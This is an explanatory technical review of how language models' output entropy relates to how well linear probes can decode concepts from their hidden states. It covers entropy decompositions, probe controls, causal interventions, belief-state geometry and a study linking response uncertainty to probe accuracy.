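# Output entropy and the quality of internal concept representations in language models

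## What are output entropy and concept representation quality, and how are they measured?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for each possible continuation. Output entropy measures how widely those probabilities are spread. It is low when one continuation has nearly all the probability and high when many continuations share it. Concept representation quality measures how accurately a simple classifier can recover a property of the text from the numbers the network computes internally. The property might be whether a statement is true, what part of speech a word is, or which country a city is in.

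It is hard to tell from the literature whether, as one might expect, a network represents concepts poorly in text whose continuation is uncertain. Many studies measure only output entropy or only representation quality, or something closely related to one of them, so the definitions matter.

### From text to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier positions into the current one, using weights that add up to one. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual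 stream. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state.

Only the hidden state of the last layer feeds the prediction directly. In the notation of Medina, Isufaj and colleagues in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (2026), the model multiplies that vector h by an unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. The product z = W_U h holds one score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

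p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The logit lens extracts a provisional prediction from an earlier layer. It takes the hidden state at, say, layer 10, usually applies the model's final normalisation step, and then applies the unembedding matrix and the softmax as though the state came from the last layer. This produces a probability distribution over tokens at that depth, so researchers can track its entropy from layer to layer. The method needs no training. However, the unembedding matrix fits the last layer, and earlier layers may store the same information along directions that the matrix does not pick up. A flat distribution under the lens is therefore only weak evidence that a layer lacks the information.

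### Output entropy

Output entropy is the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and all others have zero. The first contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits, the second 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, and the last two 0.125 × 3 = 0.375 bits each, for a total entropy of 1.75 bits. Two to the power 1.75 is about 3.4, so the uncertainty is the same as in a choice among about 3.4 equally likely tokens. Entropy ranges from zero, when the next token is certain, to the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 15.6 bits for 50,000 tokens.

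Total entropy does not show what the model is uncertain about. The same 1.75 bits can come from uncertainty about which class of token comes next (between-class entropy) or, when the class is settled, about which member of it comes next (within-class entropy).

Papers that use the same formula may apply it differently. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) computes entropy over the whole vocabulary at every position after the sixth. Medina and colleagues keep only the k tokens with the highest logits, rescale their probabilities to add up to one, and score an answer by its most uncertain positions. Their token entropy cannot exceed log₂ k, so it should not be compared with entropy over the full vocabulary. Some papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

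### Loss, confidence, calibration and response uncertainty

Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. In the example above, the loss is 1 bit if the text continues with the first token and 3 bits if it continues with the last. The entropy is 1.75 bits in both cases because it is calculated from the model's probabilities alone.

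Averaging makes a model's loss and its output entropy easier to confuse. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard identity H(p, q) = H(p) + D_KL(p ‖ q), in which p is the true distribution of text and q is the model. The average loss, H(p, q), equals the entropy of the text, H(p), plus a penalty for the mismatch between text and model. The model's own entropy, H(q), does not appear in the identity.

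Per-token loss can't substitute for a measurement of output entropy, because the two can move in opposite directions. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, continue prompts, and compared the entropy at each step with the loss on human text. The loss stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of the generated text rose. Two common interventions lowered entropy but raised loss: a lower sampling temperature, which sharpens the distribution, and instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions.

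The probability of the top token is another common substitute for entropy, but it doesn't show how the remaining probability is spread across other tokens. If two tokens each have probability 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If one token has probability 0.5 and 1,024 others share the rest equally, the top probability is still 0.5 but the entropy is 6 bits.

Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together. Under the usual definition, which Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) illustrate in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, 80% of the predictions that a classifier makes with 80% confidence should be correct. A model can have high entropy and still be well calibrated. For example, a model that gives heads and tails equal probability for a fair coin has one bit of entropy and is perfectly calibrated. Accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse. *Large Language Models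 Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that, across six pairs of models, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but also raised calibration error by 13.1%.

Response uncertainty is how much a model's answers vary when someone asks it the same question many times. To measure it, Nakkiran and colleagues sample many answers, use a second language model to reduce each to a short canonical form, and count how often each meaning occurs. Semantic confidence is the share of answers that have the most common meaning, and semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings. Semantic entropy can differ sharply from token entropy. For example, a model asked for the capital of France might begin its answer with "Paris", "It's" or "The", so its first token is uncertain even though every answer means the same thing.

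### Reading a concept with a probe

A concept here is any property of the input or of the upcoming text that someone can label. The standard way to test whether hidden states encode a concept is with a linear probe. A researcher runs labelled text through the model, stores the hidden states from one layer, and trains a small classifier or regression to predict the labels from those vectors, keeping the model's own weights frozen. The probe's score on examples held out from its training is the concept's decodability.

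*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) does this for twelve concepts in two models of the Pythia family, whose developers released snapshots from throughout training. For categories such as part of speech or type of named entity, the probe is p(y | h) = softmax(W(h − h̄) + b), where h̄ is the average hidden state and W and b are learned parameters. For numerical targets, such as the log-probability of a word, it is ŷ = w·(h − h̄) + b₀. The probes are linear because a more powerful probe could compute the concept itself, which would make its score less informative about the model.

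Three scores are common:

- **Accuracy** is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly.
- **AUC**, also written AUROC, applies to yes-or-no concepts. It is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher probe score than a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance.
- **R²** is for numerical targets: the share of their variance that the probe's predictions account for.

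Accuracy is misleading when some labels are rare. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) includes a test on counting open brackets in Python code, where only 7 of 16 possible label values occurred. Plain accuracy and balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, differed by up to 0.55.

### Why a high probe score needs a control

A probe can also score well by memorising which label goes with each word. If "dog" is nearly always a noun, a probe that recognises the word "dog" gets the part of speech right, whether or not the hidden state represents parts of speech. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising. They called the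 probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control task its selectivity.

On ELMo, an earlier, non-transformer language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer was about as accurate on real parts of speech (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The choice of score also changed which layer ranked higher. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Any claim that concepts are "better represented" at one depth than at another can therefore depend on the choice of score.

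A probe's control has to account for any shortcut the probe could use. Hidden states from a chain of reasoning also encode their position in the chain, and a probe could score well from position alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) therefore creates controls by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position. Probes with the real labels still beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

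*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because a control task gives "love" a single tag, although in English it can be a noun or a verb, so the control hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests the assumption that the control score depends on the probe alone, and finds that the score drops substantially when the hidden states come from a randomly initialised model. The score that selectivity subtracts therefore depends partly on the representation. Selectivity is a rough correction for memorisation, but it is still a better guide than raw accuracy.

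### Decodable does not mean used

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present, and later layers may not use it. To show that the information affects the output, a researcher has to change the representation and check whether the output changes.

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, measured both the models' outputs and their internal representations on the same examples. They studied "is part of" and "is a kind of" relations in five domains and four models. In one such relation, Paris is the child and France is the parent. They approximate the model's computation from child to parent with a linear map, then invert the map to get one direction in the hidden space for each parent, instead of training an ordinary classifier. Accuracy is the share of children whose hidden state aligns best with the correct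 parent's direction. To test causality, they subtract the "part of France" direction from the hidden state of "Paris" at every layer, add "part of Germany", and count a success if the model then gives Germany a higher probability than France.

| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B causality | Qwen3 14B accuracy | Qwen3 14B causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
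| Research topics | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Persons | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organizations | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

For organisms, the parent is nearly as readable in Qwen3 14B as in the smaller Llama model, but the edit works 12% of the time in Qwen and 65% in Llama. When Sakata and colleagues shuffled the parent labels at test time, accuracy fell from between 0.74 and 0.84 to below 0.02, so the accuracy figures are not an artefact of the method. The edit's success also depends on its direction, since random directions of the same size succeeded 0.14% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 56% for the real ones.

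Sakata and colleagues kept only the examples that a model had already answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, so information about which group an organism belongs to does reach Qwen3 14B's output by some route. The failure to control the model through these particular directions therefore doesn't show that it makes no use of that information.

Jiang makes a similar point about the opposite intervention, in which researchers delete the probe's direction and take a small drop in performance as proof that the model did not need the concept. In small sequence models, Jiang deleted the direction and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. This can happen when the hidden state stores the same fact twice, as h = (y, y), because deleting the first copy disables the old probe but leaves the second copy intact. When Jiang kept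 removing directions until no linear probe could beat chance, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their task accuracy, while deleting random subspaces of equal size reduced it by under 3%. Most of the models' accuracy therefore depended on representations that had looked unused. A failed intervention on one direction is thus much weaker evidence than a successful one.

### Other quantities called entropy

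Several papers on hidden states use the word "entropy" for something other than uncertainty about the next token.

Matrix-based entropy describes how widely a set of hidden vectors spreads out in space. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix Z, form the table of their inner products K = ZZᵀ, and divide its eigenvalues λ_i by their sum, tr(K), so that they add up to one like probabilities. The entropy of order α is then

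S_α = (1 / (1 − α)) · log Σ (λ_i / tr(K))^α

and the limit as α approaches 1 is the familiar Shannon formula. If all the vectors point the same way, the result is zero. If N vectors of equal length are all perpendicular to one another, it is log N. Neither the vocabulary nor any concept label enters the calculation. Skean and colleagues count it among their metrics of "representation quality", which invites confusion with decodability, but vectors can spread widely without making a given concept any easier to read.

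Medina and colleagues computed token entropy and a matrix-based entropy for the same answers and describe the two as statistically near-orthogonal. Some wrong answers had low token entropy but widely scattered hidden states. A result about one entropy therefore cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

Attention entropy applies the Shannon formula to the attention weights. It is higher when a position spreads its attention over more earlier tokens. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared attention entropy with next-token entropy over 97,995 tokens of model-written reasoning and found a weak negative correlation of −0.19.

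A probe's output also has an entropy, because the probe assigns probabilities to its classes. For example, a true-or-false probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits. This entropy measures the probe's uncertainty about the concept, which may be much higher or lower than the language model's uncertainty about the next token.

### What a study compares

The last source of disagreement is the unit of comparison. The claim that entropy correlates with better representations could apply to inputs, layers, training checkpoints or whole models, and a pattern at one of these levels may not hold at another.

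King and colleagues show how the levels differ, though they use a geometric measure instead of decodability. They relate entropy to curvature, meaning how sharply the path of hidden states bends over the last few tokens. Across tokens, entropy tends to be higher when the path bends more, but the correlation peaks at about 0.15, which accounts for roughly 2% of the variance. Across layers, they compare how well each layer's curvature predicts the same entropy value, because a model has only one output distribution at each position. The prediction is best in the middle layers, where the paths are straightest. Measuring a separate entropy for each layer requires the logit lens. Across checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B, the link between curvature and entropy is weak at first and rises sharply around 0.7% of the way through training.

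Two quantities measured over training can rise or fall together only because almost everything changes as a model learns. One can also change while the other stays nearly constant. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. From the first checkpoint measured, step 1,000, a probe read the target variable with an AUC of at least 0.990 at every size. Over the same checkpoints, the AUC of the 12-billion-parameter model's own answer scores rose from 0.524 to 0.909. The probe's AUC was near its maximum from the start, so decodability could not track this change in the output.

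Comparisons between models have the fewest data points and the most differences to account for. Two models may split the same sentence into different tokens and have vocabularies of different sizes, so even their per-token entropies are not on the same scale.

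## Does either quantity determine the other?

Neither quantity determines the other. A model's output entropy can take almost any value while its hidden states, and therefore its probe scores, stay the same. Its output probabilities can also stay the same whether or not a probe can read a given concept from its hidden states. Training rules out many of these combinations, but some remain possible even in a perfect next-token predictor.

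### Rescaling the logits

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy is 1.20 bits. Halving the logits to 1, 0.5 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 and an entropy of 1.47 bits. Doubling the original logits to 4, 2 and 0 gives an entropy of 0.64 bits. The tokens have the same order of probability in all three cases.

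The logits are z = W_U h, and a probe takes only the hidden state h as input, so halving the unembedding matrix W_U halves every logit without changing any probe's score. If W_U is instead multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero, the entropy approaches its maximum. As the factor grows, the entropy approaches zero, unless two tokens tie for the highest logit. Halving h has the same effect on the output as halving W_U, and a linear probe can compensate by doubling its weights. Trained networks contain neurons that similarly rescale the logits with little effect on their order.

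Training favours one logit scale, though. If the true probabilities in the example are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, a model with the halved logits ranks the tokens correctly but has about 0.09 bits of extra loss per token. A well-trained model therefore has roughly the right scale on text like its training data. Sampling at a different temperature changes the scale again but leaves the hidden states for a given text the same.

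### Information that never reaches the output

Models with identical outputs can differ in how well they represent a concept. For example, we could append a number to any model's last hidden state, 1 if the sentence so far is true and 0 if it is false, and give that number zero weight for every token in the unembedding matrix. A probe could then read truth perfectly, but no token probability would change. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that the probabilities depend only on the part of the hidden state that lies in one particular subspace, so components at right angles to it have no effect.

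Changing the coordinates of the hidden space affects neither output entropy nor how well a linear probe can decode concepts. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, multiplies every hidden state h by an invertible matrix G and replaces the unembedding matrix U with UG⁻¹. The logits stay the same because UG⁻¹Gh = Uh. Multiplying a linear probe's weights by G⁻¹ preserves its outputs in the same way. The matrix-based entropy of the hidden states does change, because it depends on lengths and angles, which is one more reason not to treat it as a measure of decodability.

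The outputs of a real model constrain its last layer more than the example of the appended number suggests. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) assume that the hidden states span the whole hidden space, and that the differences between unembedding vectors do too. They consider this easy to satisfy in a model like GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer hidden dimensions. If two such models of equal width give every token the same probability in every context, their last hidden states must be linear transformations of each other, so a linear probe can read any concept equally well from either model. The full set of output distributions therefore determines linear decodability at the last layer, but output entropy doesn't, because it reduces each distribution to a single number.

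The guarantee also fails if the two models agree only approximately. Nielsen and colleagues prove that their output distributions can be arbitrarily close while no linear map relates their hidden states. They build the second model by permuting the unembedding vectors among the tokens and moving the hidden states to match. They then lengthen all the unembedding vectors. Both models end up with nearly all their probability on the same token, so their outputs converge, but their hidden states remain as different as before. Lengthening the vectors scales up the logits, so the construction drives entropy towards zero. When two models are nearly certain of the same token, their agreement is weak evidence that they represent the text alike. The paper reports a similar effect in image classifiers, some of which performed about equally well with dissimilar representations.

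### Uncertainty between classes and within them

Even when the output does reflect a concept, total entropy can be a poor guide to how clearly it does so. To see why, sort the vocabulary into classes so that each token t belongs to exactly one class c. The probability of the class, P(c), is the sum of its members' probabilities. The probability of the token once the class is fixed is q_t = p_t / P(c). Since p_t = P(c) · q_t, its logarithm is a sum:

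log₂ p_t = log₂ P(c) + log₂ q_t

Averaging both sides over the tokens, weighted by p_t, and reversing the sign gives

H(token) = H(class) + H(token given class)

The first term on the right is the between-class entropy. The second is the within-class entropy, averaged over classes in proportion to their probability.

Compare two next-token distributions:

| | dog | cat | wolf | hammer | Total entropy | Between classes | Within classes |
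|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.90 bits | 0.47 bits | 1.43 bits |
| Second distribution | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits | 0 bits |

The classes here are animals and tools. The first distribution has almost twice the entropy of the second, but it assigns 90% of its probability to animals, while the second assigns them 60%. Most of the first distribution's entropy comes from uncertainty about which animal comes next.

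The split depends on the choice of concept. If the classes are pets (dog and cat) and everything else, their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so the first distribution has a between-class entropy of 0.97 bits. Its total entropy is still 1.90 bits. The same output can therefore have fairly low entropy across the classes of one concept and high entropy across those of another.

Suppose the model's probabilities are the true ones given the context. The entropy between classes then limits how accurately a probe can predict the class of the next token, but the entropy within classes does not. No probe can guess animal or tool correctly more than 90% of the time on average in contexts like the first, or more than 60% in contexts like the second. If the concept is instead a property of the text so far, such as its language, the context may already determine it, and the output entropy then doesn't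 limit the probe's accuracy.

Semantic entropy is the counterpart of between-class entropy for whole answers. Its classes are meanings. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a method that puts two answers in the same class if each implies the other.

### Belief states with the same prediction

In natural text nobody knows exactly what an ideal predictor should represent. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, got around this by training small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token at each move. The network receives only the tokens. An ideal observer who knew the rules could compute a belief state after each token, meaning a probability for each hidden state. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities,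 and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one hidden state to another, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

where 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Their simplest example repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The hidden state is the position in the cycle. An observer who joins at a random point has these beliefs about which of the three comes next:

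| Tokens seen | Next is 0 | Next is 1 | Next is R | Uncertainty about position | Uncertainty about next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the first three rows, the observer goes from knowing nothing about the position to being certain of it, while next-token entropy stays at one bit. In the last two rows, the observer is certain of the position both times, but the entropy differs by one bit.

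A trained network can keep belief states apart even when its next-token prediction does not require it to. One process that Shai and colleagues tested, RRXOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An ideal observer of this process can be in 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The researchers fitted a linear regression from the transformer's hidden states to the correct beliefs, then measured how far apart each pair of belief states lay inside the network. These distances closely matched those between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched those between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

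A network has a reason to keep a distinction that is useless for predicting the next token, because it may matter for a later one. After 0, 1 in the simpler process, the next token is a coin flip but the one after it is certainly 0. In a transformer, however, the last hidden state at a position is used only for the prediction made there, while later positions draw on the earlier layers. The RRXOR results are consistent with this. The regression failed on each layer alone, including the final one, and succeeded only when the researchers concatenated the hidden states of all layers. For Mess3, a process in which different belief states give different next-token predictions, the geometry could be read from the final layer.

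These systems were tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and the experiments didn't test whether the networks use the beliefs to make predictions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned sequence models on many small datasets to see how they generalised. The correct label in each dataset depended only on the underlying state, such as the position of the pieces in Othello. The models tended to treat different states alike if the same next tokens were legal in both. The difference between those states may still have been decodable from the models' activations, but the models didn't rely on it when they learned a new task.

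Later work extends the findings on belief geometry but doesn't repeat the RRXOR test. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports linear belief geometry in recurrent networks as well as transformers. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five independent processes at once. The networks stored a separate belief about each process, using about 10 dimensions where a joint belief would need 242. But each belief in those processes corresponds to exactly one next-token distribution, so the experiment can't distinguish beliefs from predictions.

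*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) provides the test closest to natural language. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea pushed its hidden states along one of eight fixed directions. The active direction lasted about 20 tokens on average, then switched to a neighbour on a ring. A second transformer, with 110 million parameters, was trained only on this text. A probe on its best layer predicted the beliefs of an ideal observer, which had access to the first model's probabilities, with an R² of 0.49. The state the probe rated most probable was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for chance.

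A model can reach much of that score without learning the ring. A control model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random among the same eight directions reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%. Jerpelea attributes the gap in R², about 0.08, to the learned order of the states. The gap disappeared on text before the first switch, where knowing the order doesn't help. Each token gave only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about the active direction, so a predictor can go from guessing the state to being nearly sure of it over a few dozen tokens while its uncertainty about the next word hardly changes.

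### From next-token prediction to log posteriors

*What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) gives a general reason to expect a good predictor to encode beliefs about how its text was generated. A perfect predictor's hidden state must contain everything in the context that bears on the next token. If the text comes from an unknown source or a process with unobserved states, the posterior, meaning the probability of each possible source or state given the text so far, contains all of that information. In small transformers trained on random draws from distributions with unknown parameters, linear probes recovered the statistics needed to estimate those parameters. Probes on the hidden state at the tenth token recovered that token almost perfectly but the previous nine only roughly, which suggests that the network kept a summary of the earlier tokens rather than a copy.

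Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, derive a specific form for the hidden state. In their model of text, c is one complete setting of all the underlying concepts, for example French, polite and about sport. It generates both the context x and the next token y, which are independent of each other once c is fixed. Bayes' rule then gives, for any c,

p(y | x) = p(y | c) · p(c | x) / p(c | x, y)

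Take logarithms and average over c, weighting each setting by p(c | y):

log p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | y) log p(c | x) + a_y − r_y

Here a_y depends only on the token, and r_y is the average of log p(c | x, y). A language model computes the same log-probability as h(x) · u_y minus a normalising term, where h(x) is the last hidden state and u_y is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. Subtracting the equation for a reference token y₀ removes the normalising term:

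h(x) · (u_y − u_y₀) = Σ_c [p(c | y) − p(c | y₀)] log p(c | x) + (a_y − a_y₀) − (r_y − r_y₀)

There is one such equation for each token. With as many suitable tokens as the hidden state has dimensions, the system has a single solution. If the r terms are negligible, that solution is

h(x) ≈ A · log p(c | x) + b

where log p(c | x) is a vector with one entry for each setting of the concepts. The last hidden state is then a linear transformation of the log posterior, plus a constant.

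The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model has learned the true next-token probabilities.
- The vocabulary contains enough tokens whose unembedding differences are linearly independent, which is the diversity condition again.
- The context and the next token together almost determine the setting of the concepts.
- The distribution p(c | y) differs very little among the tokens used in the equations.
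- For any given context, swapping one of these tokens for the reference token barely changes the log posterior.

The diversity condition is mild, but the others are harder to accept for real text. Context and next token are independent given the concepts only if the concepts include much of the exact wording, since "San" makes "Francisco" more likely than the topic alone does. The fourth assumption also works against the conclusion, because the differences p(c | y) − p(c | y₀) that it requires to be small are the same ones that carry the log posterior into the hidden state through A. The approximation is therefore informative only if the neglected terms shrink faster than these differences.

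Liu and colleagues further assume that the context alone nearly determines the concepts, which implies that a linear probe can separate texts that differ in a single concept. They tested this on 27 binary concepts in models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families. For each concept, they computed the difference between the hidden states of contrasting examples and compared it with the weights of a trained linear probe. Each probe aligned with its own concept's direction much more than with the others. This agrees with the theory but doesn't directly test the log-posterior formula, because nobody knows the true posterior for natural text.

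### Why an accurate posterior can go with high entropy

A hidden state can represent the posterior over a concept exactly even when the text doesn't determine the concept's value. If a passage is equally compatible with two authors, the correct posterior is 0.5 for each. A regression probe can recover these probabilities exactly, while a classifier that must name the author is right only half the time on such passages. The measured quality of the representation therefore depends on whether the probe is scored against the posterior or the label.

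High output entropy can also come from a posterior that is completely certain. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the next-token distribution is a mixture, p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) p(c | x). Standard inequalities for the entropy of a mixture place the output entropy between two limits:

Σ_c p(c | x) H(y | c) ≤ H(y | x) ≤ Σ_c p(c | x) H(y | c) + H(c | x)

The sum on both sides is the average uncertainty about the token that would remain if the concept were known, and H(c | x) is the uncertainty about the concept. When H(c | x) is zero, the two limits meet and the output entropy equals H(y | c). For example, if the context makes it certain that an animal's name comes next and 1,024 names are equally likely, the output entropy is 10 bits. Researchers have built a small truth-encoding transformer that likewise has a clear posterior and an uncertain output.

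Output entropy can also be low when uncertainty about the concept is high. If both possible authors would end the sentence here, the next token is a full stop and the output entropy is near zero, although the posterior over authors is still evenly split. Output entropy tracks uncertainty about the concept only when different values of the concept lead to different next tokens and the uncertainty about the next token that remains once the concept is known stays about the same.

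### Why the encoding is linear, and where the theory stops

A network could hold all this information in a form that no linear probe can read. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require linear encoding, so the explanation for why trained networks encode beliefs linearly must also involve how they learn. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues argue that the softmax with cross-entropy loss and the tendency of gradient descent to settle on some solutions rather than others together promote linear encoding.

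*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* addresses which concepts become readable. When the hidden state has too few dimensions to keep everything, training favours directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, a direction's priority is the product of its frequency and its usefulness. The directions predicted by the theory were also the most linearly readable in synthetic data, small trained transformers and pretrained language models. A direction can be useful for prediction even when output entropy remains high. For example, knowing that an animal comes next is useful even if it leaves a thousand candidates.

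Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, divides a linear probe's excess error into a part inherited from pretraining and a part due to the limited number of labelled examples. Under Wang's conditions, a model that predicts tokens accurately also assigns similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts. In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens, the distance between two groups' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the difference between their contexts. In this theory, prediction error controls the geometry of the vectors, and prediction error is not the same as output entropy, as explained earlier.

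Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that much of this theory covers only the last layer. The derivations start from the product of a hidden state and an unembedding vector, and only the last hidden state enters that product directly. But probes usually work best in the middle of the network. In one transformer trained on Othello games, a linear probe read the board with 99% accuracy at the fourth of seven layers. In a study of properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy in a 28-layer language model, probes did best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues list why probes work best in the middle as an open problem. The RRXOR network illustrates one possible part of the answer, since distinctions that the next token did not require had no further use in its last layer.

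## Are concepts easier to decode when the model's answers are less uncertain?

In the most direct test so far, concepts were easier to decode when the model's answers were less uncertain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling*, repeatedly asked six models for dates and locations. Probes recovered these best for the items on which a model's answers varied least. The study measured response uncertainty on questions that asked for the same concept the probe decoded. Studies that average token entropy over whole responses or prompts find much weaker links with model performance.

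### Sorting items by the spread of answers

Wang and colleagues took up this question after they failed to train a probe to read the prices of fashion products from a model's hidden states. When they asked GPT-4 for the prices directly, its answers were highly inconsistent. To test whether the two problems are related, they used six datasets from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Three contain dates: the death years of 37,539 historical figures, the release years of 31,321 artworks (songs, films and books) and the publication years of 28,389 news headlines. The other three contain the coordinates of places in New York City, the United States and the world.

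An instruction-tuned model answered a short prompt about each item, such as "Return the death year of George Washington", typically 20 times at temperature 1. The researchers used the variance of the answers as the item's response uncertainty. They sorted the items from most to least uncertain and divided the list into overlapping windows. For Llama 3.1 8B, each window held 6,000 items and started 1,000 items after the previous one. For each window, they trained a linear probe to predict the true date or location from the hidden state of the name's last token at layer 25 of 32, and averaged its R² over five random train-test splits. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation across windows between average response uncertainty and this R². A correlation of −1 means that the probe improves with every fall in uncertainty.

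| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Mistral-Small 24B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | −0.98 | −0.88 | −0.83 | −0.92 | −0.95 | −0.99 |
| Artworks | −0.99 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.94 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| News | −0.71 | −0.98 | −0.67 | −0.68 | −0.90 | −0.99 |
| New York City | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.96 | −0.99 | −0.99 | −0.88 |
| United States | −0.98 | – | −0.94 | – | −0.87 | −0.96 |
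| World | −0.92 | −0.91 | −0.74 | −0.97 | −0.98 | −0.99 |

The two gaps are cases in which the model gave nearly the same answer every time for almost every place, so the places couldn't be sorted by uncertainty. Answers also barely varied for many places in the World dataset, so Wang and colleagues used only the 20,000 most uncertain of its 39,585 items. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about items on which a model is consistent. Consistent answers can also be wrong. *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (2025), which has models match table entries to known entities, describes cases in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

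The correlations also look more precise than they are, because the windows overlap. Neighbouring windows for Llama 8B share five-sixths of their items, so the Figures dataset yields about 32 windows but only six with no items in common. Windows for the 70B and 72B models held 12,000 items each, so the New York dataset yields only about eight, and even the first and last share thousands of places. This overlap smooths out fluctuations and makes a correlation near −1 easier to reach. The negative sign is more convincing than the exact values, since it recurs in all 34 combinations of model and dataset. Each point is an average over thousands of items, so a correlation of −0.98 doesn't mean that the uncertainty about one person's death year predicts the probe's error for that person.

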